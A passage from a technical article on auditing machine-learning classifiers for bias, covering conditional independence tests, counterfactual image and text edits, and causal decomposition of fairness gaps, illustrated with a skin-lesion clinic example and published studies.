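B ← thickness → lesion's appearance → Ŷ

and holding the label fixed does not block it, because both thick and thin melanomas have the label "melanoma". The chest drains in the X-ray datasets raise the same problem, since doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse.

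The test for coloured patches has a similar weakness. Reimers and colleagues ran it on 10,000 images, over 9,000 of them from the children's study, so among the benign lesions, patches tend to accompany young skin and whatever else was particular to that study. A classifier that responded only to those things could fail the test without using the patches. Nauta and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the patches themselves affect predictions, because they pasted patches into photographs without changing the patients' skin, though they studied a different classifier.

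Wrong labels can cause false alarms even if thickness plays no part. Suppose a classifier recognises every melanoma from the lesion alone and ignores age, but the clinic has recorded a fifth of its melanomas as benign. Among the lesions labelled benign, 7.9% of those in older patients and 2.2% of those in younger patients are melanomas. The classifier gives these lesions high scores, so age and score are dependent within the "benign" class. This dependence remains because the auditor has held the label Y fixed rather than the true condition D, which is the common cause.

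Even when a positive result is not a false alarm, it does not identify exactly which feature the model uses. If a network's prediction is a function of age, it is also a function of the logarithm of age, since each determines the other. Reimers and colleagues conclude that their test can identify a feature only up to an invertible function. The test also flags any feature that contains a relevant one. For example, the length of a lesion's border carries information about its area, so a model that used only the area could appear to use the length. A positive result is better read as showing that predictions carry information about B beyond what the label explains.

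### Why no test works for all data

Holding thickness fixed as well as the label could remedy the false alarm about pen marks, but thickness is continuous, which Shah and Peters proved makes the statistical problem fundamentally harder.

A test is valid at the 5% level if it reports a dependence at most 5% of the time whenever the variables are conditionally independent. Its power is the probability that it detects a dependence that exists. Shah and Peters show that if the variable held fixed is continuous, any test that is valid for all continuous distributions has a power of at most 5% against every possible dependence. Such a test detects dependence no better than one that ignores the data and reports a dependence at random 5% of the time.

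No two melanomas have exactly the same thickness, so the auditor must compare marked and unmarked lesions of similar thickness. The doctors' marks and the model's scores might both depend on thickness so irregularly that they differ even between lesions of nearly equal thickness. With a finite number of lesions, nobody could distinguish that from a direct connection between mark and score. Testing ordinary independence does not have this problem, because shuffling one variable always shows what chance would produce.

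The theorem does not apply to the original test when the label has only a few values. As Shah and Peters note, an auditor can then test for ordinary independence within each class and combine the results. However, this test can still raise the false alarm about thickness. Grouping melanomas as thick or thin would help only if marks and scores did not vary with thickness inside each group. Recording many separate characteristics does not solve the problem either, because soon every lesion has a unique combination and there are no matching lesions to shuffle.

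Useful tests therefore need assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several that statisticians have used, including a known formula for the data, accurate knowledge of how one tested variable depends on the variable held fixed, and a guarantee that such relationships change smoothly. In the clinic, smoothness would mean doctors treat melanomas of almost equal thickness in almost the same way. This assumption about doctors seems reasonable, but the auditor must justify it with evidence from outside the data.

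Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. The auditor predicts the mark and the model's score separately from thickness, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each lesion. If mark and score are independent at every thickness, these products average zero. The test is valid if both predictions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of lesions. It can miss dependence between mark and score when the prediction errors are uncorrelated.

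Whether the test is valid can depend on how its formulas are fitted, even when they have the correct form. In *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases*, Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023) simulated 250 cases with 500 background variables, only a few of which mattered. The two tested variables were independent given the background, and linear formulas described all the relationships correctly. When they fitted these formulas with a method that favours using few variables, the false alarm rate was fairly close to the intended 10%. With another standard method for fitting the same kind of formula, the test was invalid most of the time.

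### Holding an image or a text fixed

The auditor may have only the photograph, with no measurement of thickness. In that case, the auditor needs to hold fixed what the photograph shows about the lesion while allowing the mark to vary. Holding the whole photograph fixed would make the test useless, because a trained classifier always gives the same photograph the same score, leaving no variation for a mark to explain.

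One approach is to crop out the lesion and summarise it with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or text. In *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) used embeddings to test whether brain scans were related to personality traits once confounders such as age were taken into account. Existing tests could not handle a whole scan, so they replaced each scan with an embedding. With more data, they confirmed several earlier findings of no relationship.

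In their method, the image is one of the two tested variables, and the confounders are ordinary measurements. An embedding that loses information can then hide a dependence but not create one. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) extends the approach to cases in which the variable held fixed is also embedded. The auditor of the skin classifier would need this extension.

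This second use of embeddings is much riskier. Thams and Lundborg (2026) show in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* that if an embedding omits something that influences both tested variables, the test can report a dependence that does not exist, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. For example, if an embedding described the lesion's colour well but its thickness badly, doctors' marks and the model's scores would remain correlated through thickness, just as they did when the auditor held only the label fixed.

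Thams and Lundborg also calculate the size of the error for tests based on correlated prediction errors, like that of Shah and Peters. If the two variables are truly independent given the original image, the false correlation is

|λ| × √(R²_B × R²_Ŷ)

Of the variation in B that the embedding leaves unexplained, R²_B is the share that the full image would explain. R²_Ŷ is the same share for the prediction, and λ is the correlation between the two parts the embedding misses. If the shares are 0.2 and 0.45 and the missed parts are perfectly correlated, the false correlation is 0.3. The false correlation is zero if the embedding misses nothing about one of the variables or if the missed parts are uncorrelated.

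An auditor can protect against this error by declaring an upper limit on the square root in advance, and reporting a dependence only if the observed correlation is too large for the embedding to explain under that limit. The data cannot establish the limit, although a richer embedding can show that a proposed limit is too low. The problem can also arise with good embeddings. When Thams and Lundborg used a language model to generate texts for which the tested variables were known to be independent, every embedding they tried, including the language model's own internal states, biased the ordinary test.

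### Direct use and use through other inputs

Holding the label fixed does not separate the direct influence of a sensitive attribute, such as age, from its indirect influence. Suppose the clinic's doctors marked 80% of melanomas in older patients and 60% in younger ones, and that the model whose only input is the mark still gave scores of 0.636 with the mark and 0.077 without it. Melanomas would then score 0.524 on average in older patients and 0.413 in younger ones. The test result would suggest that the model uses age directly, although age is not among its inputs.

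Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, distinguish the two by pairing an unconditional test with a conditional one. Their method, CONDOR, examines rankings, such as a list of job applicants from best to worst, when the auditor cannot query the system that produced them. Let A be the sensitive attribute, X the legitimate inputs and Ŷ the position in the ranking. CONDOR tests whether A and Ŷ are dependent overall and whether they are dependent given X. The conditional test holds the inputs fixed, whereas Reimers and colleagues hold the label fixed.

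| A and Ŷ overall | A and Ŷ given X | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | No influence |
| Dependent | Independent | Indirect influence, A → X → Ŷ |
| Dependent | Dependent | Direct influence, A → Ŷ |
| Independent | Dependent | Causally impossible |

The clinic's model uses only the mark as input, yet its scores are statistically dependent on age overall. But every patient with a marked lesion scores 0.636, and every patient with an unmarked one scores 0.077, so the two tests correctly indicate an indirect influence. If the model also used age, older and younger patients with marked lesions would have different scores, and the tests would indicate a direct influence. They give the same result for any model that responds to age both directly and through the mark, so they do not show how much of the influence takes each route.

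The conclusions depend on three assumptions: the inputs influence the ranking, the ranking does not influence the inputs, and nothing in the graph influences the sensitive attribute. Ferrara and colleagues also assume that the system had no information besides those inputs. If an employer's system reads applicants' postcodes but the auditor's records omit them, any influence race has through postcode will look direct.

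The "impossible" case can occur. Suppose one group of applicants averages 60 points on an entrance test and another averages 50, with the same spread around each average. If a system adds 10 points to the second group's scores, its ranking is independent of group. But among applicants with the same original score, those in the second group rank higher, so ranking depends on group given the score. In their proof, Ferrara and colleagues assume that independence means no path is open, which rules out two influences that cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence in nature, but people who design rankings sometimes aim for it.

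To run the conditional test, CONDOR removes the parts of the attribute and the ranking that the inputs can predict, then measures how strongly the remainders are related on a scale from 0 to 1. Next, it models how the attribute depends on the inputs, uses that model to generate 1,000 artificial versions of the attribute, and checks how often these produce a relationship at least as strong as the real attribute does. This second step is exact only if the model of the attribute is correct, and Shah and Peters' theorem shows that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

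In simulations with 1,000 individuals, CONDOR generally distinguished cases with a direct influence from cases without one. Ferrara and colleagues also built rankings from real records of criminal defendants and of people's incomes, controlling how much weight the sensitive attributes received. When they replaced the attributes with random noise, CONDOR correctly found no direct influence, while two established tests reported a dependence.

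CONDOR was less sensitive on the defendants' records. It reported no influence as long as the sensitive attributes had less than half the weight in the score. Ferrara and colleagues call this correct, but by their own standard any weight above zero is a direct influence that an ideal audit would detect. "No influence" in the table means that two tests did not find a dependence, and both may lack the statistical power to find one.

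Finally, they applied the scheme to five datasets without adding any influence of their own. Most sensitive attributes fell into the "no influence" category, but race had a direct influence in the income data. The "ranking" in this case came from the outcome recorded in the dataset, not from a trained model, so the finding concerns a dependence in the data that a model might learn.

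## Changing the bias variable and watching the prediction

A conditional dependence test can wrongly suggest that a model uses pen marks when it scores melanomas by their thickness, because doctors mark thick melanomas more often. An auditor who can run the model on new images can check more directly by drawing a mark on a photograph that has none, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the two scores. If the model uses thickness and not pen marks, the scores would be the same.

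The comparison works because the auditor decides which photographs have a mark, so marks are no longer correlated with thickness. However, the two photographs must differ only in the mark. Ink is easy to add, but it is hard to make a patient look ten years younger without changing anything else.

### Average and individual effects

The average effect of a yes-or-no bias variable B on the prediction Ŷ is

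E[Ŷ | do(B=1)] − E[Ŷ | do(B=0)]

where E stands for the average over all inputs. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced this quantity as a way of explaining image classifiers. A concept, in their usage, is any property of an image that people can name, such as the presence of a car. The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

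For example, the skin clinic's first model uses age and pen marks, and half of the patients are older. If every photograph had a mark, the average score would be (0.75 + 0.4375) / 2 = 0.594. If none did, it would be 0.080, so the average effect of a mark is 0.513. Comparing the photographs that already have marks with those that don't gives a larger difference, 0.636 − 0.077 = 0.559, because marked patients are more likely to be older and the model gives older patients higher scores.

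The effect for one individual is the difference between the model's scores for two versions of the same photograph. It is 0.625 for an older patient and 0.402 for a younger one. An auditor can calculate this difference by running a fixed model on both versions, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Individual effects can cancel out in the average. For the model that swaps its scores for large and small melanomas when a mark is present, the average effect among melanomas is zero, even though the average size of the change is 0.4.

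### Making the changed input

Changed inputs are most reliable when the auditor controls the process that generates them. Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single bar, whose direction determined the class and whose colour was the bias variable, so they could redraw any bar in the other colour. They also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. In both cases they could calculate the exact effect of the change on the prediction.

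This let them check estimates from a generative model, which learns from example images to produce new ones. Their model compressed an image into a short code, then rebuilt it from the code together with a specified class and value of B. They used it to generate pairs of images from the same random code with different values of B. They also encoded real images, generated versions with the opposite value of B, and compared each version with its original. The table gives some of the results, along with the plain difference in average prediction between images with and without B.

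| Images | Share with B in each class | Exact effect | Generated pairs | Real image and generated version | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
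| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The plain difference was always too large. The generated pairs came close to the exact effect, but the edited real images sometimes missed most of it. In the third row, an auditor relying on the edited images would have concluded that colour had almost no effect on the network's predictions.

Generators also learn which properties go together in their training data. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), edits to a person's smile, eye colour or hair often change the clothing, background or lighting too. A generator can also fail to make the intended edit. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), the generator suppressed attempts to add beards to women in celebrity photographs, because such images are rare in its training data.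 A baseline method added the beards, but with visible artefacts. If an edit leaves the image as it was, an unchanged prediction does not show whether the classifier relies on the property being tested.

### Changing the variable by degrees

Comparing two values of B can miss what happens between them. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. A classifier might predict an older age for grey hair but return to "young" for white, since some young people bleach their hair. The first and last predictions would then be the same.

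Their method makes the change in small steps. An image-editing model receives an instruction such as "change the fur color to black", and a numerical setting controls how strongly it follows the instruction. The researchers raise the setting gradually, record the classifier's output at each step, and calculate

(1/n) Σ |∂Ŷ/∂b|

where the sum runs over n equally spaced values b of the bias variable. They call the result the expected property gradient magnitude. A value of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. If B has only two values, it reduces to the size of the individual effect.

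A permutation test distinguishes a systematic response from noise by shuffling the outputs 10,000 times and comparing the original score with the shuffled ones. It detects even tiny systematic responses. In an experiment with cats and dogs, a score of 0.00006 for background brightness was statistically significant.

That experiment used three networks. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When the researchers darkened a dog's fur or brightened a cat's, the two biased networks usually changed their predictions. The scores alone separated the networks less clearly. For one dog, the biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, while the ordinary one, whose prediction never changed, scored 0.0099. The difference was larger across ten cats, where the biased networks scored 0.0121 and 0.0108 and the ordinary one scored 0.0064.

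Penzel and Denzler also returned to the coloured patches in the ISIC archive. They trained four kinds of network to distinguish melanomas from benign moles, once with patches in half of the benign images and once with no patches. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images that the networks had classified correctly, using five different patches for each. The accuracies below are for test images that included patched moles.

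| Network | Accuracy, trained without patches | Accuracy, trained with patches | Gradient score, trained without patches | Gradient score, trained with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.9% | 89.1% | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.1% | 91.4% | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 88.3% | 92.2% | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.4% | 87.4% | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

A developer who looked only at these accuracies would choose the biased version of every network, but adding a patch made three of the four biased versions classify the melanomas as benign on average. The exception was ViT-B/16, which also had the lowest gradient score of the four.

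An effect measured on one image may not hold for another. The researchers tracked eight kinds of network as the networks learned to tell young faces from old ones. After most rounds of training, greying one young person's hair changed the prediction of a DenseNet121 pretrained on general photographs. The same edit hardly affected predictions for a second young person, perhaps because her visible makeup was a stronger sign of youth.

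Researchers who can change the real object don't need an editing model. Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable in front of a neutral background, and found that rotating the toys changed how closely CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, matched each one to its description. CLIP identified the toys correctly throughout.

### An audit of chest X-ray classifiers

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used generated images to audit classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The bias variable was the view, which is the direction the X-ray beam takes through the patient. The beam can pass through a standing patient from back to front, or from front to back, which is more common when a patient is too ill to stand.

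The researchers drew ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 images from a public collection, tying effusion more closely to the back-to-front view each time. In the least biased set, 18% of back-to-front images and 10% of front-to-back images were labelled as showing effusion. In the most biased set, the figures were 81% and 0.6%. The researchers trained classifiers on each set, then used a generator to produce every test image in the opposite view. The generator uses the same three-step counterfactual calculation as the skin clinic example.

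The share of images whose diagnosis changed with the view rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. On real images, the classifiers' ranking scores stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. They tended to fall as the bias grew, but a hospital that saw only such a score would have no particular reason to suspect that the view was affecting diagnoses.

If an edit also changes other features, the result reflects the generator as much as the classifier, and this generator did change other features. In a separate evaluation, its edits produced the intended view in 99.6% of images, but another classifier's effusion prediction matched the original in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches may be that classifier's mistakes. In others, the edit may have added or removed visible fluid, and a good diagnostic model should then change its prediction.

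As a control, Xing and colleagues flipped the original images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours. The rate of changed diagnoses stayed flat across the ten levels, so the biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any alteration. But the control images never passed through the generator, so this test cannot rule out that the classifiers reacted to traces of the generation process. Regenerating each image with its original view would be a closer control.

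Comparing the ten levels provides better evidence because all the classifiers were tested on edits from the same generator. Flaws in the generator could account for much of the 11%, but they are unlikely to explain the rise to 47%. The exact rates are less certain, since in a second experiment, classifiers trained at the highest level changed their diagnosis for 59% of images, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs.

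### Checking the edits

Using classifiers to check edited images introduces another source of error. Xing and colleagues used six independently trained classifiers to check whether their generator had added or removed effusion. The measured success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47%, depending on the classifier. The classifiers ranked generators largely the same way, so such checks are more useful for comparing generators than for measuring how often an edit succeeds.

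People can check the images instead, but they then have to discard many of them. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited photographs from two collections of faces to change each person's apparent sex. Five annotators judged every pair, and the researchers kept those that at least three considered correct. This left 230 of 720 pairs in one collection and 144 of 632 in the other. A second group of annotators then confirmed that hair colour and smiles almost always stayed the same in the remaining pairs.

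Annotators can check only the features that someone thinks to list. The editing model also tended to remove makeup from women's faces, and the researchers accepted this to avoid losing those pairs. Any effect of "sex" measured on these images therefore includes some effect of makeup.

Even when a perfect edit shows that B has a small effect, the classifier may still rely on features correlated with B that the auditor also cares about. An ordinary classifier for blond hair changed its prediction in 10.3% of the first collection's pairs, compared with only 2.5% for a version trained to ignore the edit. Yet the largest gap in predictions between men and women with the same hair label was 51 percentage points for the trained version, up from 47 for the ordinary one. Jung and colleagues suggest that such classifiers may rely on features like hair length, which is associated with sex but which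 their edits were meant to leave unchanged.

Goyal and colleagues propose two easier checks for a generator. Changing the class should have a large effect on the prediction, and changing an invented label unrelated to the image should have none. On coloured digits, their generator passed the second check with an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they could still be wrong if the generator passes both.

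### Silence in recordings of fake speech

Simple edits avoid some of these problems. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that distinguish human from synthetic speech. In its causal graph, a synthesis program leaves some traces in a recording that are inherent in synthesis, and so are a sound basis for detection, and others that are by-products of how a particular dataset was made, such as unusual stretches without speech. In a standard dataset from 2019, these stretches differed sharply between real and fake recordings.

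The researchers added four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech. They argue that this cannot remove the inherent traces, which are in the speech itself. The table shows how silence at the start affected four detectors' error cost, where lower is better. Values after the edit are approximate, calculated from the published relative changes.

| Training | Original recordings | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to all |
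|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary, with a second dataset | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Non-speech trimmed from some examples | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed, with a second dataset | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

On the original recordings, the first detector seems far better than the third. Adding silence multiplied the first detector's cost by more than 60, which is strong evidence that it relied on the stretches without speech. However, the multiple is so large in large part because the starting cost was tiny, and with silence added only to the fakes, the first detector still had a slightly lower cost than the third. In the last row, adding silence to every recording doubled the cost, which does not support the researchers' conclusion that trimming freed the detectors from the shortcut completely.

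The edit may also have removed some of the speech. The detectors took inputs of about four seconds, the same length as the added silence, and Rubio and colleagues do not state whether they cut the recordings to this length before or after adding the silence. If they cut them afterwards, silence at the start would have left almost no speech in the input. The third detector's modest change suggests that enough speech remained.

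Other edits helped distinguish reliance on a shortcut from ordinary difficulty. One form of telephone compression raised the first and third detectors' costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%, as expected if it made the task harder for both. Removing the frequencies below 2 kHz from all recordings made every detector much worse. The researchers attribute this to the loss of genuine traces of synthesis, so the decline is not evidence of a shortcut.

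### Interventions on language models

Some changes to text are easy to make precisely. An auditor can replace "he" with "she", or swap the name on a job application, and compare the model's outputs. Changing a broader property such as tone requires rewriting the whole passage, usually with a language model.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used such rewrites to study reward models, which score a language model's answers and often guide its training. They found that rewriting an answer to change its sentiment also changed other things. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos. They therefore rewrote each answer twice and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

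Suppose a reward model starts from a score of 5, adds 2 points for a positive tone and subtracts 1 for typing errors. A positive answer with errors scores 6. Rewriting it as negative also corrects the errors, so the new version scores 5, and the apparent effect of tone is 6 − 5 = 1. Rewriting that version as positive again gives an answer without errors, which scores 7. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect, 7 − 5 = 2.

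Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property under study. If the rewriter added an apology only when making an answer negative, only one of the two rewrites would contain the apology, and its effect would not cancel out.

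Researchers can also intervene inside a language model. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues gave models sentence openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They measured the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". To find how much of that effect passed through a particular internal unit, they kept "nurse" but set the unit to the value it would have had with "man". The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

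## Splitting a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts

The skin clinic's first model, which uses age and pen marks, gives older patients an average score of 0.30 and younger patients 0.10. Part of this gap arises because the model responds to age, and part because older patients' lesions more often have marks. Auditors can separate the two parts with the same kind of analysis that Vig and colleagues applied inside a language model.

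The analysis starts from the observed gap,

P(ŷ | a1) − P(ŷ | a0)

where a1 and a0 are two values of the sensitive attribute A, and ŷ is a particular prediction, such as "high risk". For numerical scores, the difference between the two averages takes its place. Plečko and Bareinboim call this quantity the total variation.

The total variation alone does not show how a gap arose. In admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975, the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two hypothetical universities with this gap, which a court would treat very differently. The first ignores gender, admitting 80% of applicants to science departments and 10% of applicants to arts and humanities, but 70% of men and only 50% of women apply to science. The second ignores the department and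 admits 24% of men and 10% of women.

A gap of zero can be just as uninformative. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants using a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older applicants do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger on average. These two influences shift the gap by 14 percentage points each in opposite directions, so the company hires men and women at the same rate.

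### The standard fairness model

To separate the routes, Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into four groups, which they call the standard fairness model:

- the sensitive attribute, A;
- confounders, C, which the attribute does not influence but which may be associated with it;
- mediators, M, which the attribute may influence;
- the outcome, which can be a recorded decision Y or a model's prediction Ŷ.

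Arrows run from A to M, from C to M, and from all three to the outcome. A double-headed arrow connects A and C, so the modeller can allow for an association between, for example, race and age without explaining how it arose.

One of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples is COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend. It classified non-White people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White people. Race is the attribute, age and sex are the confounders, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. The modeller need not decide whether juvenile offences influence prior offences, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that arrows among the confounders or among the mediators do not change the effects defined below.

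### Three effects

The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when the attribute A changes but the mediators keep the values they would have had without the change. The indirect effect is the change in the average prediction when A stays the same but the mediators change as if A had changed. The spurious effect is the part of the gap that comes from the association between A and C, and it would disappear if A were set by intervention.

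Let Ŷ(a, M(a′)) be the prediction for someone whose attribute is a along the direct arrow, but whose mediators have the values they would have had under a′. Then

Direct = E[Ŷ(a1, M(a0))] − E[Ŷ(a0, M(a0))]

Indirect = E[Ŷ(a1, M(a1))] − E[Ŷ(a1, M(a0))]

Spurious = (E[Ŷ | a1] − E[Ŷ | do(a1)]) − (E[Ŷ | a0] − E[Ŷ | do(a0)])

The first two are known as the natural direct and indirect effects, because the mediators take the values they would naturally have, not values that an experimenter chooses. Adding them cancels the term they share and leaves E[Ŷ | do(a1)] − E[Ŷ | do(a0)], the total effect of the attribute. Adding the spurious effect then gives the observed gap:

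E[Ŷ | a1] − E[Ŷ | a0] = Direct + Indirect + Spurious

Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect effect in the opposite direction, from a1 to a0, and subtract it, which gives the same total.

### The split at the skin clinic

At the clinic, A is age (a1 for older patients, a0 for younger ones) and the mediator, B, is the pen mark. Doctors mark 28% of older patients' lesions and 16% of younger patients'. The table shows the model's average score for each combination of age and marking rate.

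| Age the model receives | Marks as common as in younger patients | Marks as common as in older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| Older | 0.225 | 0.300 |

The lower left figure, for example, is 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.125 = 0.225. It is the average for a hypothetical group of older patients whose lesions have marks only as often as they would if the patients were younger.

The formulas go down the left column and then across the bottom row, which gives a direct effect of 0.225 − 0.100 = 0.125 and an indirect effect of 0.300 − 0.225 = 0.075. We could equally go across the top row and then down the right column, which gives an indirect effect of 0.148 − 0.100 = 0.048 and a direct effect of 0.300 − 0.148 = 0.152. The two effects add up to 0.20 on either route.

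The split depends on the order because age and the mark interact. A mark adds 0.625 to an older patient's score but only 0.402 to a younger patient's. The older group has marks on an extra 12% of its lesions. These extra marks raise the group's average score by 0.12 × 0.625 = 0.075 if the model treats the patients as older, and by 0.12 × 0.402 = 0.048 if it treats them as younger. If marks added the same amount at every age, the two splits would be the same.

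Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two orders, which here gives a direct effect of 0.138 and an indirect effect of 0.062. The average treats both groups alike, but it is a convention, and an auditor who reports only the average hides how strongly the two causes interact.

The spurious effect is zero because nothing in the clinic's graph influences both age and the score. To see a nonzero spurious effect, suppose a model ignores age and scores marked lesions 0.6 and unmarked ones 0.1. It serves two hospitals. The first marks half of its lesions and the second marks a tenth, regardless of the patient's age. The first hospital is in a retirement town and treats three quarters of the older patients but a quarter of the younger ones. Older patients then have marks 40% of the time and an average score of 0.30, compared with 20% and 0.20 for younger patients. The gap of 0.10 is entirely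 spurious, because making a patient older would not change the hospital, the mark or the score.

When there are several confounders, an auditor may want to know how much each contributes to the spurious effect. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) divides this effect among the exogenous variables behind the confounders, by adding those variables one at a time and recording how much of the effect each explains. If the model has no hidden common causes, the auditor can compute the terms from observational data alone.

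### When the data can give the answer

The term E[Ŷ(a1, M(a0))] describes a person who is older in one respect and younger in another, so nobody can observe it. But Plečko and Bareinboim prove that all three effects are identifiable under the standard fairness model. The direct effect, for instance, becomes

Σ (E[Ŷ | a1, c, m] − E[Ŷ | a0, c, m]) P(m | a0, c) P(c)

where the sum runs over all values of the confounders and mediators. With no confounders, the clinic's figures give (0.75 − 0.4375) × 0.16 + (0.125 − 0.036) × 0.84 = 0.125, as before.

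The crucial assumptions are that C contains every variable that creates a non-causal association between the attribute and the mediators or the outcome, and that the mediators and the outcome have no other hidden common cause. The second is hard to defend for human decisions, because a doctor's diagnosis and the mark she draws may both depend on a feature of the lesion that nobody recorded. It is easier to defend for a model's predictions if M, C and A include all of the model's inputs, because nothing else can then influence Ŷ. The auditor can also run the model on combinations of inputs that are rare in the data.

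An image classifier lacks this advantage. If the clinic's model received photographs and the auditor recorded only the marks, any influence of age through wrinkles or hair would count as part of the direct effect.

Even a correctly computed effect can hide opposite effects within the population. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's hiring examples, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, while older women are 20 points more likely to be hired than older men. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of gender is zero, although the company uses gender in every decision. Computing the effect separately for each age group reveals the discrimination. The same assumptions are enough to identify these group-level effects, but not the effects for a single person.

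### A salary gap in census data

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to 2018 United States census data on government employees. The men earned about $14,000 a year more than the women. The confounders were age, race and nationality. The mediators were marital and family status, education and information about the person's work. They calculated the direct and indirect effects for the women in the data and averaged each effect over the two orders.

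| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

The three estimates add up to $13,431, close to the rounded gap, but the formula in the same work subtracts the spurious term, which would give $16,781. The published sign of the spurious term is probably reversed, and the confounders probably narrow the gap slightly. We can't confirm this from the figures alone.

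Plečko and Bareinboim treat the large direct effect, their main finding, as evidence of "disparate treatment", the legal term for using a protected attribute in a decision. The evidence is weaker than the narrow margin of error suggests, because the margin covers only sampling error and the direct effect includes any influence through mediators missing from the data, such as the seniority of a person's post.

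### What it costs to remove an effect

Removing an effect from a model's predictions usually makes them less accurate. The clinic's model has a mean squared error of 0.0998. If the developers drop age and refit the model on marks alone, the error rises to 0.1063. If they then drop the marks too, so that every patient scores 0.2, it rises to 0.16. If they drop the marks first instead, the error rises to 0.15, and dropping age then raises it to 0.16. Dropping age therefore adds 0.0065 to the error if it is dropped first and 0.01 if it is dropped second.

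*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) calculates the accuracy lost by removing each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The three effects can be removed in six orders, so the paper averages the loss from removing each effect over all six. This average is the effect's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among its contributors.

They also require the remaining effects to stay as large as they are in the recorded outcomes. Dropping an input does not ensure this. When the clinic's model uses only age, it scores older patients 0.3 and younger ones 0.1. The gap is still 0.20, but the direct effect has grown from 0.125 to the full 0.20.

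Using the census data again, they trained neural networks to predict salaries with different combinations of effects removed. Removing the indirect effect lowered accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect reduced the gap most per unit of accuracy lost, and in their scenario the government chooses the network without the direct effect. They found similar tensions in COMPAS and credit data, and conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in conflict from a causal viewpoint.

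This conclusion depends on measuring accuracy against the recorded salaries. An unconstrained model will almost always fit those records better than a constrained one. If the government underpaid women, part of the lost accuracy is the constrained model's failure to reproduce that underpayment.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard for individuals in 2017. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same for the same person had the sensitive attribute been different. In one reading, this means

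P(Ŷ(a1) = y | a, x) = P(Ŷ(a0) = y | a, x)

for every prediction y, where a and x are the person's actual attribute and other recorded characteristics, and Ŷ(a1) is the prediction she would have received with attribute a1. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the original definition can also mean something stricter, namely that the prediction must stay the same for every individual and not just on average among people with the same records.

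The clinic's model fails both versions. The older woman whose melanoma has a mark beside it has a score of 0.75. According to the clinic's equations, if she had been younger, her lesion would have had a mark with probability 3/7. Her score would have been 0.4375 with the mark and 0.036 without it, or 0.208 on average.

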